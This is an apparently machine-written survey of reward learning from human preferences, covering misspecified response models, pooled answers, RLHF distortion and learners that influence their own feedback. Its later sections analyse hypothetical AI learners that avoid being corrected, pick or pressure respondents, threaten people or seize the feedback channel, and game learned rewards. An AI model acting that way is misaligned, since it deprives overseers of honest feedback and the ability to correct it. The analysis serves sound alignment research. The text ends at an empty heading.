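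Random error can also mislead a learner that has to make trade-offs. Suppose people prefer A to B by 0.5 and C to D by 0.4. They answer the question about A and B at random 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is tedious, but make no such errors on the question about C and D. The learner infers gaps of 0.35 and 0.4. If it must choose between A with D and B with C, it picks B with C, although people would prefer A with D.

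Allowing for too much random error causes the opposite problem. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. If no answers are random, a learner with that assumption infers 0.56 instead of 0.5 for the short reply, a small error. But when the true gap is 4 units, people choose the better option 98 per cent of the time. The learner's model allows at most 95 per cent, so the inferred gap grows without limit.

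### Do small modelling errors stay small?

A designer who knows about the length bonus can have the learner subtract an estimate of it. If the estimate is 0.9, the learner infers a gap of 0.4 in favor of the short reply, and if it is 0.4, the learner infers a gap of −0.1. The inferred gap is off by as much as the estimate is, so improving the response model always helps.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) investigated whether this is true in general in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They studied demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and the learner infers the reward function from the person's actions. They measured the error in the learner's model of the person as its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two match and grows as they become more different.

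The first result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions and to any set of observed actions. It shows that a hypothetical person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model while the learner still gets their reward function badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes their taste, with values near 0 meaning they like low numbers and values near 1 meaning they like high ones. This person likes low numbers but is also drawn to an interval around 1 that is a trillionth wide, where the probability density of their choices is a billion times higher than the learner expects. They choose a number in that interval less than once in a thousand times, so the learner's model is almost right. But if the only choice on record is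 1, the learner concludes that they like high numbers.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data. They derive a more encouraging bound for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their values:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average covers the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, and it is larger when the probabilities of actions depend more sharply on the reward. Roughly, the assumption requires that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The assumption can fail even in simple tasks, such as one on a three-by-three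 grid where going up is best when the parameter is low or high, but not in between.

The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter of its value. The guarantee can also be very loose. For people with false beliefs about the results of their actions, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in those beliefs. In their grid tasks, which have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that multiple is 75,000.

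The experiments went much better than this worst case. In the grid tasks, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the landing pad's location by watching someone steer a spacecraft. Errors in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's location improved as its model of the players shifted from near-perfect play towards how they really played. This was a fairly easy test, since the reward function had only one unknown number and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct one, which a real designer wouldn't have.

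### From demonstrations to queries

None of these results used preference queries, but some of the reasoning carries over. A question with two options has no tiny interval that could contain a large bias. If the learner's predicted probability for each answer is nearly right, the inferred gap in utility is usually nearly right too, except on very one-sided questions. Raising the share choosing A from 50 to 50.5 per cent changes the inferred gap by 0.02, but raising it from 99 to 99.5 per cent changes it by 0.7. The standard formula is also log-concave in the utilities, so it meets the smoothness condition as long as the gaps stay within fixed limits.

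But a small bias on each question can add up. Suppose every extra 100 words earn a reply a hidden bonus of 0.1. The bias hardly affects a comparison between replies of similar length, but a reply 1,000 words longer than another gains a full unit. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest score, so it may find replies far longer than any that people compared.

A small error in the reward function can also cause a large loss once the learner acts on it. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward function itself because they don't know which environment the learner will act in, and can't rule out one that greatly amplifies a small error.

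### Options the respondent never considered

An answer is evidence about a person's values only when compared with the other answers they could have given. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) examine what happens when the learner is wrong about these alternatives. In their example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

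Respondents may not read every option in a preference query. Suppose three replies are worth 1, 0 and 2 units, with the best one at the bottom of the page. Only 10 per cent of respondents read that far, and the rest choose between the first two. With b = 1, the replies receive about 68, 25 and 7 per cent of the choices. A learner that assumes everyone read all three will rank the best reply last, estimating its value at 1.3 units below that of the reply that is actually worst.

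Freedman and colleagues tested this problem with demonstrations in four simulated grids. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set, and the learner interpreted that choice as if it came from a different set. The table shows how much reward the learner lost on average, compared with a learner given the person's real options. A negative number means the learner with the wrong set did better.

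| Could the person choose the best route? | Options the learner assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options didn't matter. The high average in the last row comes from a few bad cases, the worst of which lost 24.7. In these cases, the person had no good routes available and chose the least bad one. The learner's list of options contained that route and several better ones, but none that were worse, so it concluded that the person wanted the longest route with the most lava, the opposite of what they actually wanted.

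The researchers suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes these reversals less likely. This advice can fail, as in their own peanut example, where the shopper had noticed only one packet and the robot wrongly assumed two. When someone has considered only one option, their choice contains no information about their tastes. If the learner assumes they also considered a better option, it will wrongly infer that they prefer the worse one.

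The sets in these experiments were mostly random, so the averages don't show how often real people's blind spots cause reversals. The researchers also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the square called the goal. The learner treated the goal as just one feature among several and stopping elsewhere as a reasonable alternative, and this small misunderstanding worsened its performance by 0.67.

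### Judging the decision or the result

The learner can also be wrong about what respondents are judging. When people compare clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual response model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how well the agent acted. They score each clip by its regret, the amount by which the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. If actions have predictable results, then

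regret = V(start) − (rewards within the clip + V(end))

where V is the total future reward that an agent could earn from that point by acting perfectly. A lower regret is better.

For example, suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and every step has a reward of −1. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Clip A ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With b = 1, the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will choose A.

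Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual model ranks the first clip higher because it ends before the car hits the wall. The model can also rank someone who buys a winning lottery ticket above someone who sensibly keeps the money. When luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues adjust the regret so that it depends on the decision rather than the outcome.

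Unlimited answers based on regret are provably enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on summed reward don't guarantee this in several settings, including tasks that can last for different lengths of time. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, and the learner mistakenly adds 2 to each step's reward. Comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, so summed-reward answers can't reveal the mistake. But each step now has a reward of 1, so the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. Answers based on regret would rule out this reward function, because people who held it would prefer clips in which the agent avoids the goal.

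The researchers collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did, and led to policies that served people's interests better. The regret model assumes that respondents can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible in tasks they don't know well. The researchers also suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and how the question is presented, so a designer may be able to tell respondents which to judge instead of guessing.

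Mistaking regret for reward can be harmless. If the learner works out the regret of every action exactly and treats its negative as the reward, good actions score 0 and mistakes score less. The best policy is therefore still to make no mistakes. But Marklund and colleagues cite later work by Knox's group in which agents trained on approximate versions of this score performed poorly.

### Means mistaken for ends

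In the example with two clips, a learner that assumes people compare summed reward can account for 98 per cent of them preferring clip A only by assigning more reward to the squares near the goal, although nothing good happens there. The learner then treats moving onto those squares as valuable in itself, when people approved of those steps because they led towards the goal.

Marklund and colleagues show how little of this confusion is enough to cause serious harm. In their example, described earlier, an agent waits 15 steps on average for an opportunity, loses 1 while preparing and gains 20 at the goal. They define the degree of confusion as a number β between 0 and 1:

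learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × anticipated future reward

With these numbers, the agent correctly completes the cycle when β is below about 0.126. Above that, it prepares forever. If the wait is 150 steps and the goal is worth 200, a β of 0.012 is enough to make it prepare forever. The reward function is then almost 99 per cent correct, but the resulting behaviour is as bad as possible. Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out environments like this.

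A similar failure occurred in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the function rewarded being there.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learns from comparisons of therapy transcripts may reward each short success. A cured patient leaves, which ends the rewards, so the system may earn the most reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever. A provider would notice and fix this fault, but the researchers warn that the system could then settle on another intermediate step.

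The researchers acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to be such a neat mixture of true and anticipated reward. The ladder shows that the same failure can occur in a more complex environment, but not how common it is.

### Combining answers from different people

Most systems pool answers from many people and fit a single reward function, as if one person had given them all. This can produce the wrong reward function even if every answer is correct.

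Suppose 60 people prefer A by 1 unit and 40 prefer B by 5. If everyone chooses the option they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, and the standard formula puts A ahead by 0.41. But the average utility favours B by (40 × 5 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 1.4. If the 40 people preferred B by only 1 unit, the answers would be the same, and the average would favour A by 0.2. The learner can't distinguish the two cases because the answers don't show how strongly people feel.

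Random error can help here. If the same people answer according to the standard formula with b = 1, the 60 choose A only 73 per cent of the time, while the 40 almost always choose B. A then receives 44 per cent of the answers, so the learner correctly prefers B, although it estimates the gap at 0.24 instead of 1.4. People make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes give the learner some information about how much they care. Once b exceeds about 1.6, people answer reliably enough that A gets most of the answers again.

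According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the developers of many prominent systems keep only the majority's answer to each comparison and treat the other answers as noise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats pooling as an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model, such as who they are or what instructions they followed. In its hypothetical example, a company asks users of a college admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most students but much worse for those who need the money.

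### Pooling as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a learner fitting the standard formula to pooled answers ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the other options. The result assumes unlimited answers, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model that can assign any score to any option.

The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average win rate equal its observed one. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as the observed win rates.

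Adding a near-copy of an existing option can therefore change which option wins. In the earlier example, 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. Suppose they all answer without error and are also offered B′, a copy of B with slightly clumsier wording, which everyone likes a little less than B.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
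| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. This matters for language models because they often produce several versions of the same answer. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the learned reward can then depend on how many versions happened to be in the sample.

The Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average", in addition to any deliberate safety training.

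Real reward models also can't score every possible reply separately. They calculate scores from shared features, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model scoring replies by a weighted sum of features can rank one reply below another even if every respondent prefers the first. This happens because misranking that pair lets the model fit a larger number of other comparisons.

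Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling produces a ranking that matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people differ much more about the grants than about other content. The researchers also prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from error-free comparisons with hidden context, however many there are.

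They also measured the effect of hidden context in a dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful reply, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

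| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which instructions lay behind each comparison, so it traded one aim against the other. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply. The range is wide when the two aims conflict. Judging replies by the bottom of this range reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4 per cent, and agreement about helpfulness was 66.2 per cent.

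Average utility isn't always the right standard. It requires a common unit for different people's preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a minority with extreme views could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first reply.

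### How much welfare can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a pooled learner can fall short if the aim is to maximize average utility. A method's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility. In the paper's model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people answer according to the standard formula.

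They prove that if each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

For example, if b = 4.6, people choose an option worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1 per cent of the time. Suppose 18.7 per cent of people value a special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits 50–50. A learner with many options to choose from can only guess which one is special. It will probably pick an ordinary option, which has an average utility of 0.081, instead of the special one, which has 0.187.

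The table compares this limit with the most that RLHF can lose when nothing restricts how far training may move the model.

| b | Chance of choosing an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, rather than giving each reply a score.

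RLHF can do much worse when, as is usual, a penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Suppose b = 5 and there are three replies, X, Y and Z. Of every 100 people, 97 value X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other three value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, which usually wins. Y beats Z 3.6 per cent of the time and X beats it only 3.2 per cent, because the three people who like Y almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores Y above X. If the starting model hardly ever produces Z, the penalty stops training from making Z common, so training favours Y, with an average utility of 0.03, over X, with 0.19. In a direct comparison, 71 per cent of people would choose X over Y, but that pair is too rare in the data to change the ranking.

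This construction gets exponentially worse as b rises, but it depends on a large mismatch between the replies people compare and those the model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. A match is closer to practice when developers collect comparisons of their own model's outputs.

Actual losses may be much smaller than these limits. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against ratings they had held back. With Nash learning, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28 per cent more utility. A method that served different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. This method requires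 data on which groups each person belongs to. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among a language model's replies.

The limit on what any method can guarantee assumes that the learner has one answer per person. With only one, a population that is indifferent between two replies looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of respondent, under some assumptions about the structure of their preferences. But the learner can use this information only if it tracks which answers came from the same person. RLHF, as Gölz and colleagues model it, doesn't, and they prove that its distortion can still be as high as the one-answer limit no matter how many questions each person answers.

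## Learners that can influence the answers they receive

A learner that acts while it is still learning can change the evidence it gets, because it chooses whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the question. Designers can avoid this by separating learning from acting, so that an expert demonstrates a task first and the system carries it out afterwards. But a system that asks its users questions whenever it is unsure has to mix the two, as Christiano points out in a post on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment.

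*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways an advanced learner could steer the answers. It could put a question to the person most likely to answer as it prefers, or wait until a respondent is tired. It could use a word in a sense the respondent doesn't share. It could also choose examples that lead to the rule it prefers. Many people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, so a learner that generalises from a single case can get a different rule by picking a different case. A more powerful system could threaten respondents, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

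The wording of a question can shift answers in unintended directions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes how researchers reworded a preference query to make people's answers fit a chosen response model. In a task where moves had random results, the new wording significantly shifted answers towards the regret model, although the researchers had meant it to favour a different model.

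### Cake or death

Armstrong's essay *Cake, or death!* shows how a learner can have a reason to avoid asking questions. The learner considers two utility functions equally likely. One assigns a value of 1 to each cake it gives someone and nothing to deaths, while the other assigns 1 to each death and nothing to cakes. The learner can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before it does either, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is right, and it will treat the answer as final.

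A naive learner rates its future actions by its current values. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which it rates at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one, which it currently rates at 0.5, or to hear "death" and cause three, which it rates at 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask.

The mistake is to rate the cake at 0.5 when the programmer has just confirmed that cake is right. Christiano's post describes a delivery robot with the same fault. The robot is 60 per cent sure that a customer wants a parcel delivered to their home and 40 per cent sure that they want it at the office. Its route home passes the restaurant where the customer is having lunch and could correct it. By the naive calculation, an undisturbed trip home is worth 0.6, while a trip past the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot will therefore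 avoid the customer if the detour reduces the trip's value by less than 0.08.

A corrected learner rates each outcome by the values it will have good reason to hold in that outcome. The cake it bakes after hearing "cake" is worth 1, and the three deaths it causes after hearing "death" are worth 3. Asking is worth 2 on average, so the learner asks. In Christiano's version, the robot's goal is the utility it would expect given all its observations, including future ones. If the definition includes only past observations, the robot makes the naive calculation again.

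The corrected learner still has a flaw. Suppose it works out from other evidence that the programmer will say "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves the learner evenly split between the two utility functions, so causing three deaths is still worth 1.5, and it doesn't ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death instead, it would want to ask. Hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 units of utility to get an answer it could already predict.

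| Learner | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Rates future actions by its current values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rates them by its later values, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| Rates them by its later values, foresees "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Adopts the answer as soon as it foresees it | 1 | 1 |

The last row follows a rule that Armstrong calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a:

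expected value of P(u is correct) after taking a = P(u is correct) now

Beliefs about facts already obey such a rule. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's newspaper will convince them of something should believe it today. The rule still allows learning. For example, a question with two equally likely answers can move a probability from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, because those results average 0.5.

A reader of the essay noticed that the problem depends on what counts as a possible world. If a world includes only what happens, a world in which the learner never asks has no answer to learn from. If a world also includes what the programmer would say if asked, the learner can use its prediction of that answer without asking.

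### Statements that mix facts and values

The rule has a gap, which Armstrong shows with another version of the example. The learner can make three of the easy option or one of the hard option. It doesn't yet know which is which, but will find out before it acts. Its values are evenly split between the two, so it expects to make three of the easy option, which is worth 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the hard option is the right one. After hearing this, the learner would make one of the hard option, worth 1, so it avoids the source.

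The statement leaves cake and death each with a 0.5 probability of being right, so the rule permits the learner's behaviour. But the learner controls the connection between its values and a fact, so Armstrong strengthens the rule to cover every possible fact. For example, if death turns out to be easy, the probability that death is right must be the same on average whether or not the learner listens. Armstrong doesn't know how to build a learner that obeys the stronger rule, and he suspects the rule may be too strict to be useful.

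### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turn these examples into a general theory in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They define a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after any complete history (the full record of what the agent did and observed).

In the main example, a child is choosing between two careers. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because success is easier in banking. The child asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and adopts the reward function that parent names. This rule stays the same throughout the example, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

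| What the child believes | Properties of the rule |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts that the agent's actions can't change. Formally, there must be a way of assigning probabilities to reward functions in each possible world, independent of what the agent does, such that for every reward function R and every history:

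P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history), summed over all possible worlds

If the parents agree, the child is in a banker world or a doctor world, and asking either parent reveals which.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the average reward function it expects to learn. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable.

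But it isn't uninfluenceable. Consider a world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother hears "banker" and becomes certain of the banker reward function. The formula can produce that certainty only if banking is definitely right in every world consistent with her answer, including this one. If the child asks the father instead, the same reasoning requires medicine to be definitely right in this world. Both can't be true, so the child can't be learning a fact about the world.

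A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift the expected conclusion. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1.

### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins.

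Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins. Losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps and then loses. As in the hard option example, it has changed the connection between its goal and a fact, in this case the colour it plays. Armstrong's stronger rule would forbid the swap, because once the coin has landed heads, the probability that white should win depends entirely on what the agent did earlier.

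Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The paper's main theorem is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of worlds, has the same expected reward function after every history. Optimal behaviour depends only on the expected reward function, so it is the same under both processes.

The child's unriggable process shows what this equivalence involves. The matching uninfluenceable process assigns these reward functions to the four worlds:

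- Both parents would say "banker": 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor
- The parents would disagree, in either direction: 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor
- Both parents would say "doctor": 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker

After the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the first kind of world or in one where the parents disagree. The average of the two reward functions equals the banker function, as required. But neither parent meant that success in medicine should count against the child when both parents favour banking. The theorem guarantees that an unriggable agent behaves as if it were learning some fact, but that may not be a fact anyone cares about. The theorem also applies to the chess agent.

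### Giving up reward to reach a conclusion

A riggable process can also lead a learner to choose an action that gives less reward whichever reward function is right, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking the mother now yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child still asks the mother, even though asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right.

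They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that any riggable process would do it if suitable reward functions replaced the ones it is learning about, even if the structure of the learning stayed the same. So a riggable process may behave well only because its present goals happen not to expose the fault.

### What would have been written in the envelope

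Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to define the goal by what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. They illustrate this with an agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can't change its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. But if it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't change its goal. It can still put a message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

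The same construction works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. Each possible world then determines the probabilities of the reward functions, whatever the agent actually does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts next to a pile of money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function. The father is one square away and the mother two. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer it receives, and remains evenly split between the two reward functions if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to visit the mother, so its goal is the reward function she would name. The researchers treated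 her answer as correct when they scored both agents.

| What the agent believes | Standard agent's best policy | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
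| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, then act on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, on an unknown answer | Ask the father, then act on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent takes four extra steps to hear an answer it could already predict, because the prediction doesn't count under its rule. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would lower its expected reward. It could predict that both parents favour medicine, but until it asks, the money has a nominal value of half of 10. Neither failure depends on which parent is right.

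In the third row, the standard agent goes to the father because he is closer, and it does badly because the researchers made the mother's answer the correct one. Had they chosen the father's, the standard agent would have earned its full 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. Making a process uninfluenceable stops the agent from choosing between the parents only because the designer has already made that choice.

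The remedy also makes later correction harder. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

### Paying the learner to change its mind

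Another remedy lets people change the agent's values during operation, and removes any gain or loss from the change. The essay *Proper value learning through indifference* introduces it with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and considers a donation to Oxfam a tenth as valuable. If someone else gives the malaria charity £9, the donor loses nothing by sending their own £10 to Oxfam. Programmers can compensate an artificial agent more directly, by adding a constant to its utility. When its utility function changes from v to w, its total becomes:

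w + (the v it would have expected without the change) − (the w it expects after the change)

When the learner foresees "cake", it expects 1.5 if it keeps its values and 1 if they change. The constant is therefore 0.5, which brings the total to 1.5 either way, so the learner has no reason to avoid the programmer or seek a particular answer.

The constant also removes the benefit of learning. When the programmer's answer is unknown, asking is worth 2 to a well-designed learner and not asking is worth 1.5, but the compensated agent expects 1.5 either way and won't accept even a small loss in order to ask. Armstrong suggests adding a separate motive for learning, whose effects designers could measure. The agent will also sacrifice anything it might come to value later for a tiny gain under its present values. And the formula applies to any change the programmers authorise, so it doesn't help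 them decide which changes to authorise.

### Facts that are not worth learning

A learner can't steer an uninfluenceable process, but it may still be learning about the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that could cook or wash. An adult in one room knows which is needed, and an infant in another answers at random. If the robot adopts the first answer it hears, its learning process is unriggable but influenceable, as in the example of the child whose parents answer independently.

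The obvious improvement is to define the robot's goal as whatever the adult would say, which makes the process uninfluenceable because the robot can't change that answer. Using the infant's answer would also be uninfluenceable, for the same reason. So would finding out what the adult wants and doing the opposite, or following a fixed rule to always cook. Uninfluenceability excludes a kind of manipulation, but designers still have to decide whose answers matter and what those answers mean.

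They may also have to tolerate some influence. The essay notes that processes based on human feedback are generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback, and that a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other advantages. In the discussion below it, Armstrong says that when an AI system asks someone about their preferences, the system learns about those preferences, the person learns about them too, and the person forms some new ones. He thinks these three effects can't be cleanly separated. People need to form new preferences because their existing ones are incomplete and contradictory, but this also gives the system a way to manipulate them.

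One commenter proposed that the system should ask the questions with the highest value of information. Armstrong objected that a series of questions might lead the respondent to agree to a lobotomy and permanent drugged bliss and still score very highly. The commenter replied that an answer the system can predict has no information value, so a system that obeys conservation of expected evidence gains nothing by arranging it. The reply is correct if the system treats answers as information about something else. But if its programmers have defined the answer as permission, the system still has a reason to obtain a "yes" it can predict.

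### Does a Bayesian learner have any reason to manipulate?

An exchange in September 2016 concerned the same distinction. In *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, Armstrong compares two systems that learn what a chocolate bar is. The first only has to understand people, so it does best with an accurate definition. The second has to make chocolate bars and complete the definition itself, so it does best with a loose one, such as any collection of more than one atom. The second system may keep the accurate definition under another name for use in conversation. Critics answered that the fault was built into the example, since a sensible designer would connect the system's goals to its general knowledge. Armstrong replied that nobody had yet shown how to do so.

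A day later, Armstrong applied the argument to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. He argued that the machine would push the person into confirming whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

Christiano replied that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior". In the usual design, the person's values are fixed before the machine acts, so none of its actions change what it expects to conclude about them. He considered a machine that wrongly assumes people are perfectly reliable and that could easily make someone say they like death. If the machine's model leaves out the effect of its actions on what people say, it will believe the statement but see no benefit in causing it. If the model includes that effect, the machine won't treat a statement it caused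 as evidence. Christiano saw no intermediate case in which it would manipulate the person. Manipulation requires the designer to specify directly how the machine updates on answers, or to make the values depend on the machine's actions, and he didn't expect anyone to do either.

Taylor's heroin example, described earlier, makes the same point, because her learner expects answers to be equally reliable with or without the drug.

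Taylor then tried to work out how a machine could behave as Armstrong feared. It would need two inconsistent models, an accurate one to predict what people will say and another to interpret what they say. With her numbers, the accurate model predicts that someone given heroin will say they like it. The other model ignores the drug's effect on what they say and, as before, raises the probability that they like heroin to 73 per cent. Giving the drug then seems to be worth 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, so the machine gives it. Taylor and Christiano both found this design very odd, and Taylor knew of nobody who had recommended it.

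### The heroin model

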